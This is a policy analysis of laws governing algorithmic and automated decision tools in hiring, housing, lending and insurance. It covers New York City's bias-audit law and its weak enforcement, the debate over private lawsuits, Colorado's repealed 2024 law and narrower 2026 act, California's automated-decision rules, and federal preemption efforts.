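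By the end of 2024, a range of federal and state regulators had told firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives to their algorithms, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). New York's financial regulator proposed something similar for insurers, as Consumer Reports' *CR supports New York Department of Financial Services efforts to protect consumers* describes. Federal pressure on lenders has since weakened because the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Consumer Reports notes that lenders can still be liable for unintended unequal results under the Fair Housing Act and various state lending laws, so mortgage lenders still have a legal reason to search, but car lenders may have one only in some states. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard* asks companies to test for unequal outcomes whether or not the law requires it.

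### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and race. The law doesn't require any test of accuracy, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

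A few months later, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how employers were responding in *Null Compliance*. The researchers, from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, trained 155 students to look for audit reports and notices as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

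The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered. In February 2024, Gedye wrote about the study in Consumer Reports' *New Research* and pointed out that a company can escape the law by saying that a couple of other factors matter as much as the AI.

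Some employers may have had nothing to post because they didn't use such tools, and others may have sent notices by email or posted audits where the students didn't look. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up messages, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect warehouses or restaurants.

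The audits that employers did post looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. An employer could have a financial reason to withhold an audit. A single continuing violation would cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that used the audit as evidence could cost far more. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but hiding them would be expected to produce this pattern.

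In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it appears to, because an audit may report a dozen or more ratios, and a single one below 0.8 is enough to put the whole audit in the 53%.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that many of the ratios were unreliable. In 83% of audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 0.30, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Using this worst case, they calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When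 they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

Other audits barely tested the employer's tool. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. Auditors can also use invented data when real data are scarce, and some generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to be similar for men and women, regardless of how the real tool scores them.

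Even with good data, the prescribed calculation can miss a large gap. For tools that score applicants, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio between the groups is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 men and five women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules don't specify whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or how much access they should get.

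### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

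The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 came from researchers' lists of employers that had posted an audit, so the review missed the employers that posted nothing, the ones Wright and colleagues could not classify.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias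 audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, although their account largely matches DLA Piper's.

In the February 2024 article, Gedye relayed two of the researchers' proposals for making violations easier to find. A law could cover any tool that ranks applicants, regardless of how much the employer says it relies on the ranking. It could also require employers to upload their audits, in a standard format, to a central database. An investigator could then compare the database with developers' customer lists and ask employers why they hadn't filed. Employers might still hide bad audits unless the law also set a minimum ratio or gave some protection to those that report a problem and fix it.

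Employees could reveal some of what their employers hide. If a company pays for an audit but neither publishes nor acts on it, its staff may be the only people besides the auditor who know about it. Gedye asked New York legislators to protect workers from retaliation if they raise a problem with senior management, see no action within a reasonable time and then go public.

### Public enforcement or private lawsuits

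New York City's Local Law 144 does not let job seekers sue employers for breaking it. Consumer Reports wants laws on algorithmic decisions to include a private right of action, because federal regulators and state attorneys general have "nowhere near the capacity required" to enforce laws against algorithmic bias. Its fallback, in a 2025 position paper, is well-funded enforcement by state offices. New York's experience supports the argument about capacity, but some of the city's enforcement problems had little to do with money. Sending complaints to the right office costs little, and the city department enforcing the law had not consulted the city's own technology experts.

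An attorney general can demand a developer's records and look at all its customers together, which an individual applicant can't do. Taxpayers fund the investigation, so the office can take only a few cases. In private suits, lawyers often pay the costs up front and take a share of any award. That gives more people a reason to look for violations, but lawyers will prefer cases with thousands of possible claimants. A tenant wrongly refused one flat by a small landlord may struggle to find a lawyer under either system.

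In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) argue against private lawsuits. Both work for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. Their main example is Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, and the number of cases rose from nine in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee, for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees without making proper disclosures.

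Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study that put the average payout in such cases at $506 for plaintiffs and $11.5 million for their lawyers. This comparison seems to set one person's share against the lawyers' fee for a whole case, so it is less damning than it sounds. If the lawyers took a third of a settlement, the remaining $23 million would pay $506 each to about 45,000 people. The White Castle figure is a better argument, and the problem there is how Illinois counted violations. A legislature could allow one capped award per person instead of a penalty for every scan.

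Goldberg and Hansen object to suits by people who suffered no injury, and Consumer Reports asks for a right to sue for people "hurt by biased or faulty algorithms", so their positions are closer than they appear. But Goldberg and Hansen think existing laws on discrimination and deception make a new right unnecessary. A rejected tenant who never received a notice, however, may be unable to prove an injury, because the notice would have revealed the score. If the law requires proof of harm before anyone can sue over a missing notice, landlords face the least risk of a suit when they tell applicants nothing. A court could instead let applicants sue over a missing notice only if they were refused the flat.

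Companies also fear that lawsuits would expose trade secrets. Bedayn reports that AI companies pushed for, and generally got, provisions in the 2024 state bills that let only the attorney general sue. Goldberg and Hansen prefer that arrangement because officials can investigate first and let a cooperative company fix its mistake. They note that California's attorney general brought companies into compliance in 75% of the cases where the office sent a notice to correct a privacy violation.

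That figure shows that warnings work on the companies that receive them, but not that they deter other companies. Suppose compliance costs $50,000, the penalty is $500,000 and a violator has a 5% chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is $25,000, so ignoring the law is cheaper. If private suits raised the chance to 20%, the expected penalty would be $100,000 and complying would be cheaper. If the state must always let a company correct its first violation without a penalty, the expected penalty for that violation is zero, no matter how likely the company is to get caught.

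Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of Twitter's AI ethics team who was a US State Department AI envoy in 2024, told Bedayn that lawsuits cost too much and take too long, and proposed that accredited, independent organisations test algorithms for bias. Testing can prevent harm that a lawsuit would only compensate years later. But New York already requires independent audits, and someone still has to penalise employers that skip them. Accreditation would help more with poor audits, such as those that used random scores.

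Accredited testers may also be hard to find. In congressional testimony, Chowdhury said there were too few well-trained, objective auditors and that technology companies often hired the few who had the skills. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a plan by the researcher Deborah Raji for an oversight board that would certify auditors and set standards for their work. Demand for auditors may grow because lawmakers are now also proposing outside auditors for the most advanced AI models (Whitford, 2026, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*).

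## How much of it Colorado and California made law

Colorado came closest to enacting Gedye's whole list, but replaced the law before it took effect. *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, required notice, explanation, correction, appeal and a form of testing. Only the state attorney general could enforce it.

### The 2024 law

The law applied to AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. A system met that test if its output helped make the decision and could change it. The résumé score that a recruiter follows for 990 of 1,000 applicants would probably have qualified, even if the employer argued that the recruiter would have made the same choices without it.

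Companies also had duties that didn't depend on anyone complaining. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated.

In a Consumer Reports press release, Gedye welcomed the law as "a sorely needed floor of protections", but wanted legislators to close its loopholes before it took effect. One loophole exempted AI that performs a "narrow procedural task", a term the law left undefined. Consumer Reports feared that companies would classify résumé screening as such a task. When the bill passed, Gedye had told Consumer Reports that the state would have to enforce it aggressively "to deter bad faith interpretations".

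In a joint letter published by the Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports and its allies also asked for validity tests, which check whether a tool measures what it is supposed to. The 2024 law required an impact assessment to list "any metrics" the company used to evaluate performance, so a company that had never measured accuracy would have had nothing to list. The groups also wanted a ban on discriminatory systems and the right for consumers and local district attorneys to sue.

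Consumer Reports' summer 2025 handout, *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law*, also objected to how the law treated companies that met its documentation and other duties. Courts would presume that these companies had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Consumer Reports worried that this would confuse ordinary discrimination cases. That worry seems overstated, because the presumption applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. But it could still have helped a company with a biased tool if its paperwork was good.

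### The case against it

Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it and asked legislators to simplify it. Businesses reasonably objected to its cost. A deployer had to assess its systems every year, even if they had caused no trouble, and much of the cost would be the same for large and small employers. If an assessment costs $30,000, a company that hires 3,000 people a year pays $10 per hire, while one that hires ten pays $3,000. The smaller company might go back to having a manager skim résumés, which the law didn't cover, and the manager could be more biased than the software. Developers might also decide that Colorado was too small a market to justify the legal risk, and invest elsewhere.

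Differences among state laws add to the cost. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how Utah and Texas softened their AI laws while Connecticut passed a new one on employment decisions. Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2025, calling it "burdensome". An employer that recruits in several states may need a different notice and review process in each.

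The 2024 law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme and the impact assessment, though they still had to honour applicants' individual rights. To qualify, a firm had to use the tool as its developer intended, pass on the developer's own assessment and not train the tool on the firm's data. The exemption would have covered many companies that hire ten people a year, but not a company with 60 employees or one that trained a hiring tool on its own past hires.

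Gedye and Scherer answer the cost objection in their New Mexico slides by arguing that safeguards build trust in AI. Greater trust would help developers most if the people who distrust the software bought it. But landlords buy tenant-screening software, and a tenant who distrusts it usually has to accept it or look for another flat.

The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody could measure what it cost in practice. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs for the successor law either. The complaint is fair, but without that analysis it is also hard to argue that the costs are too high.

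### Delay and repeal

The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Attempts to amend it stalled in the 2025 regular session and in a special session that August, so legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. Polis then brought together companies, hospitals, schools and consumer advocates to negotiate a replacement.

Federal pressure grew during those talks. A December 2025 executive order criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's law on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department intervened in April 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general and xAI agreed to pause enforcement, and the court ordered the pause without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. The order also applied to any replacement passed that session.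 It covered violations up to 14 days after the court ruled on a further motion from xAI, so the suit could delay enforcement of the new act as well.

Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House.

### The 2026 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers more kinds of software than the 2024 law because a tool no longer has to be AI. Any technology counts if it processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. But the duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome.

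The employer with the résumé score has a better argument under the 2026 act than under the 2024 law. The test used to be whether the score could change the outcome and is now whether it does, so the employer could claim that the recruiter reached the same view independently. But the act lists ranking and scoring among the ways an output can affect a decision, which should help applicants.

The act exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, so a landlord who uses one to divide income by rent is exempt. An employer that pastes a developer's scores into a spreadsheet should still be covered, because the scores come from the developer's product.

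Fine print remains a problem, mostly because it can limit the developer's duties. A developer owes its customers documentation only if it marketed, configured or sold the tool for consequential decisions. If it labels a tenant score "for information only" and a landlord uses the score to refuse people anyway, the landlord still has to notify applicants. But the landlord only has to pass on whatever details about the software and its data the developer provided, so applicants could learn very little.

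The rental mix-up shows how much weaker the required explanation is under the 2026 act than under the 2024 law. Before using the software, the landlord can give notice through a prominent link on the application page. The landlord has to disclose that it uses such technology and how to learn more, but doesn't have to disclose what the software measures. After a refusal, the landlord has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The 2024 law required "the principal reason or reasons", but the 2026 act does not. "Our screening product scored you below our cut-off" might be enough, which would leave the applicant unaware of the burglary. The applicant would have to request the personal data behind the decision to find it, and then ask for a correction.

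The right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so a company has a stronger case for refusing to change a "71% probable match". The applicant would do better to argue that the burglary record is inaccurate data because it belongs to someone else.

Human review is the best-drafted part of the act. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a file would not meet these requirements. The act also drops the exception that let a company refuse an appeal in the consumer's supposed best interest, an exception Gedye had opposed in other states' bills. Unfortunately, companies must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer facing 16 hours of appeals for one vacancy might decide that reviewing them is not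 commercially reasonable.

Some of the report's main examples fall outside these rights. Colorado exempted most health-care providers and health insurers covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital using an algorithm like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would owe patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Insurers already subject to a separate Colorado law on discriminatory algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

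The act also removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk programme and the impact assessment, so no company has to check whether its screening product refuses reliable Black applicants twice as often as reliable white ones. Existing discrimination law still applies to such a product, and the act voids contracts that make one company pay for another's discrimination. This gives developers some reason to test their products, but a rejected applicant would still need to discover the pattern before suing over it.

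### Enforcement and the unfinished rules

Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. The state can skip this cure period if it can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter. An employer that knowingly failed to notify 990 applicants could therefore face up to $19.8 million in penalties if each missing notice counted as a separate violation.

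The threat of enforcement depends on someone investigating. For the 2026–27 budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act is in effect for only half of that year, and the department has other staff. Even so, Consumer Reports had asked for either private lawsuits or proper resources for the attorney general, and the act provides neither. From 2028, the department must report each year how many cases it brought and how many cure periods it offered, so legislators can see whether the money was enough.

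Much depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. The first draft appeared on August 11, 2026. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reports that the draft proposed detailed standards for material influence, explanations after a refusal and meaningful human review. A revised draft followed on October 6 and included a presumption about when software materially influences a decision. Crenshaw asked the state to narrow the presumption. Such a presumption could help applicants a great deal if it made the employer prove that a score had no effect.

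At the hearing on October 26, business groups asked for more time. Crenshaw wanted at least a year between the final rules and the start of the duties, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was vague and did not bind the office. The promise should worry consumer groups too, because a landlord could send useless explanations without committing an egregious or intentional violation. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in arguing that the draft left deployers ways to avoid responsibility.

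### California's opt-out

California's privacy agency wrote the state's rules, which also became narrower during drafting. In December 2023, Gedye called an early draft "a huge step forward for consumers" in Consumer Reports' *What to Know about California’s Proposed Rules for Automated Decision-making Tech*. Consumer Reports (2025) warned that under the May 2025 draft, fewer Californians would learn how companies used their data in consequential decisions. The agency's board approved the final rules 5–0 that July, and EPIC (2025) blamed "intense lobbying" for weakening them. StateScoop reports that pressure from Governor Gavin Newsom and industry led the agency to remove every reference to artificial intelligence. The removal matters less than it might seem because the rules cover any computation that meets their definition. Gedye's September 2025 article on the final rules for Consumer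 Reports opens by noting that companies use "less sophisticated algorithms" as well as AI for these decisions.

The regulations took effect in January 2026, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). These duties apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a company avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

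This definition covers rubber-stamped decisions, because a doctor who clicks "deny" without reading the file has not analysed anything. But it exempts carefully reviewed decisions from transparency requirements, whereas Gedye and Scherer want both review and transparency. If a recruiter studies every résumé alongside a biased score, the employer need not tell Californian applicants about the score. It would probably have to tell applicants in Colorado if the score affected the outcome.

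Where California's rules apply, they give people more than Colorado's do. The notice must say which kinds of personal information affect the output and what part any human plays. People can later ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced. They can also opt out of the automated decision beforehand, unless the company offers an appeal to a human who can overturn it.

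An appeal may help the rental applicant more than an opt-out. Before the decision, the applicant doesn't know about the namesake's burglary and has no particular reason to opt out. If the landlord takes a week to review applications by hand, someone else may get the flat first. An appeal comes after the refusal, when the applicant knows that something went wrong.

Companies don't have to offer either option for some hiring and admissions tools that assess only a person's ability to perform, as long as the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. This exception could encourage companies to test for accuracy as well as bias, but only if the privacy agency asks them for proof.

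Davis Wright Tremaine point out that Colorado's older privacy act also has an opt-out. A company must honour an opt-out request when software decides alone or a human merely reviews the result, but can refuse it when a human is more closely involved. The act generally covers people acting in a personal or household capacity, so it should help tenants and borrowers more than job applicants.

California's rules also leave out some decisions that Gedye uses as examples. They don't cover insurance, and they apply to the "provision or denial" of a service, which excludes many decisions about price. Smaller companies are exempt unless they handle a lot of personal data or make most of their money from selling or sharing it. Colorado's 2026 act applies to companies of any size, and it covers worse prices when they are likely to restrict someone's access to things like housing or credit.

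| | Gedye and Consumer Reports | Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Colorado, 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Any that help make the decision | AI that is a substantial factor | Software that materially influences the decision | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Notice | Use of the tool and how it evaluates people | Use, purpose and plain description | Use, and how to learn more | Detailed, including data and human role |
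| Explanation | Specific, accurate and actionable | Principal reasons, data types and sources | The software's role; data types and sources on request | How the system worked and its output, on request |
| Correction | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions | Separate right in privacy law |
| Appeal | Human review | Human review if technically feasible | Meaningful human review if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
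| Testing | Independent tests of bias and accuracy | Company's own impact assessment | None | Company's own risk assessment |
| Enforcement | Private lawsuits or well-funded state enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a cure period until 2030 | Privacy agency and attorney general |

California's risk assessments are the only testing duty left in the two states' rules, and they are a weak one because a company can describe a possible harm without measuring how often it happens. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists what the assessments must contain, including the purpose of the processing, its benefits and its possible harms to consumers.

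### Federal preemption

Federal law could preempt, or override, all of these state rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. In its handout on Colorado, Consumer Reports complained that technology companies and venture capital groups were lobbying for such a block while trying to gut the state's law. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates support for state regulation, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

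The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement in July 2026. In it, according to Arnold & Porter, the FTC criticises Colorado's 2024 law for forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and argues that the 2026 act raises many of the same concerns. The FTC reasons that liability for discrimination pressures developers to alter their models' outputs, and that the altered outputs could deceive customers and so break federal law.

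The theory is weak when a developer can reduce discrimination without losing accuracy, as a lender would by replacing Model A with Model B in the earlier example. The FTC would have a better case against a developer that secretly gave up some accuracy and still advertised its model as the most accurate available. But the deception there would be the false advertising, which Colorado's act doesn't require. The act's liability section relies on existing discrimination law, so the FTC's argument would threaten that older law too.

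Even if a court accepted the theory, it would have little effect on the rights Gedye most often asks for. A landlord can tell an applicant about a score, correct a court record and have a person review the refusal without altering the software's output. A policy statement also doesn't repeal a state law. Arnold & Porter advise companies to expect Colorado's requirements to apply from January 1, 2027, despite the uncertainty.
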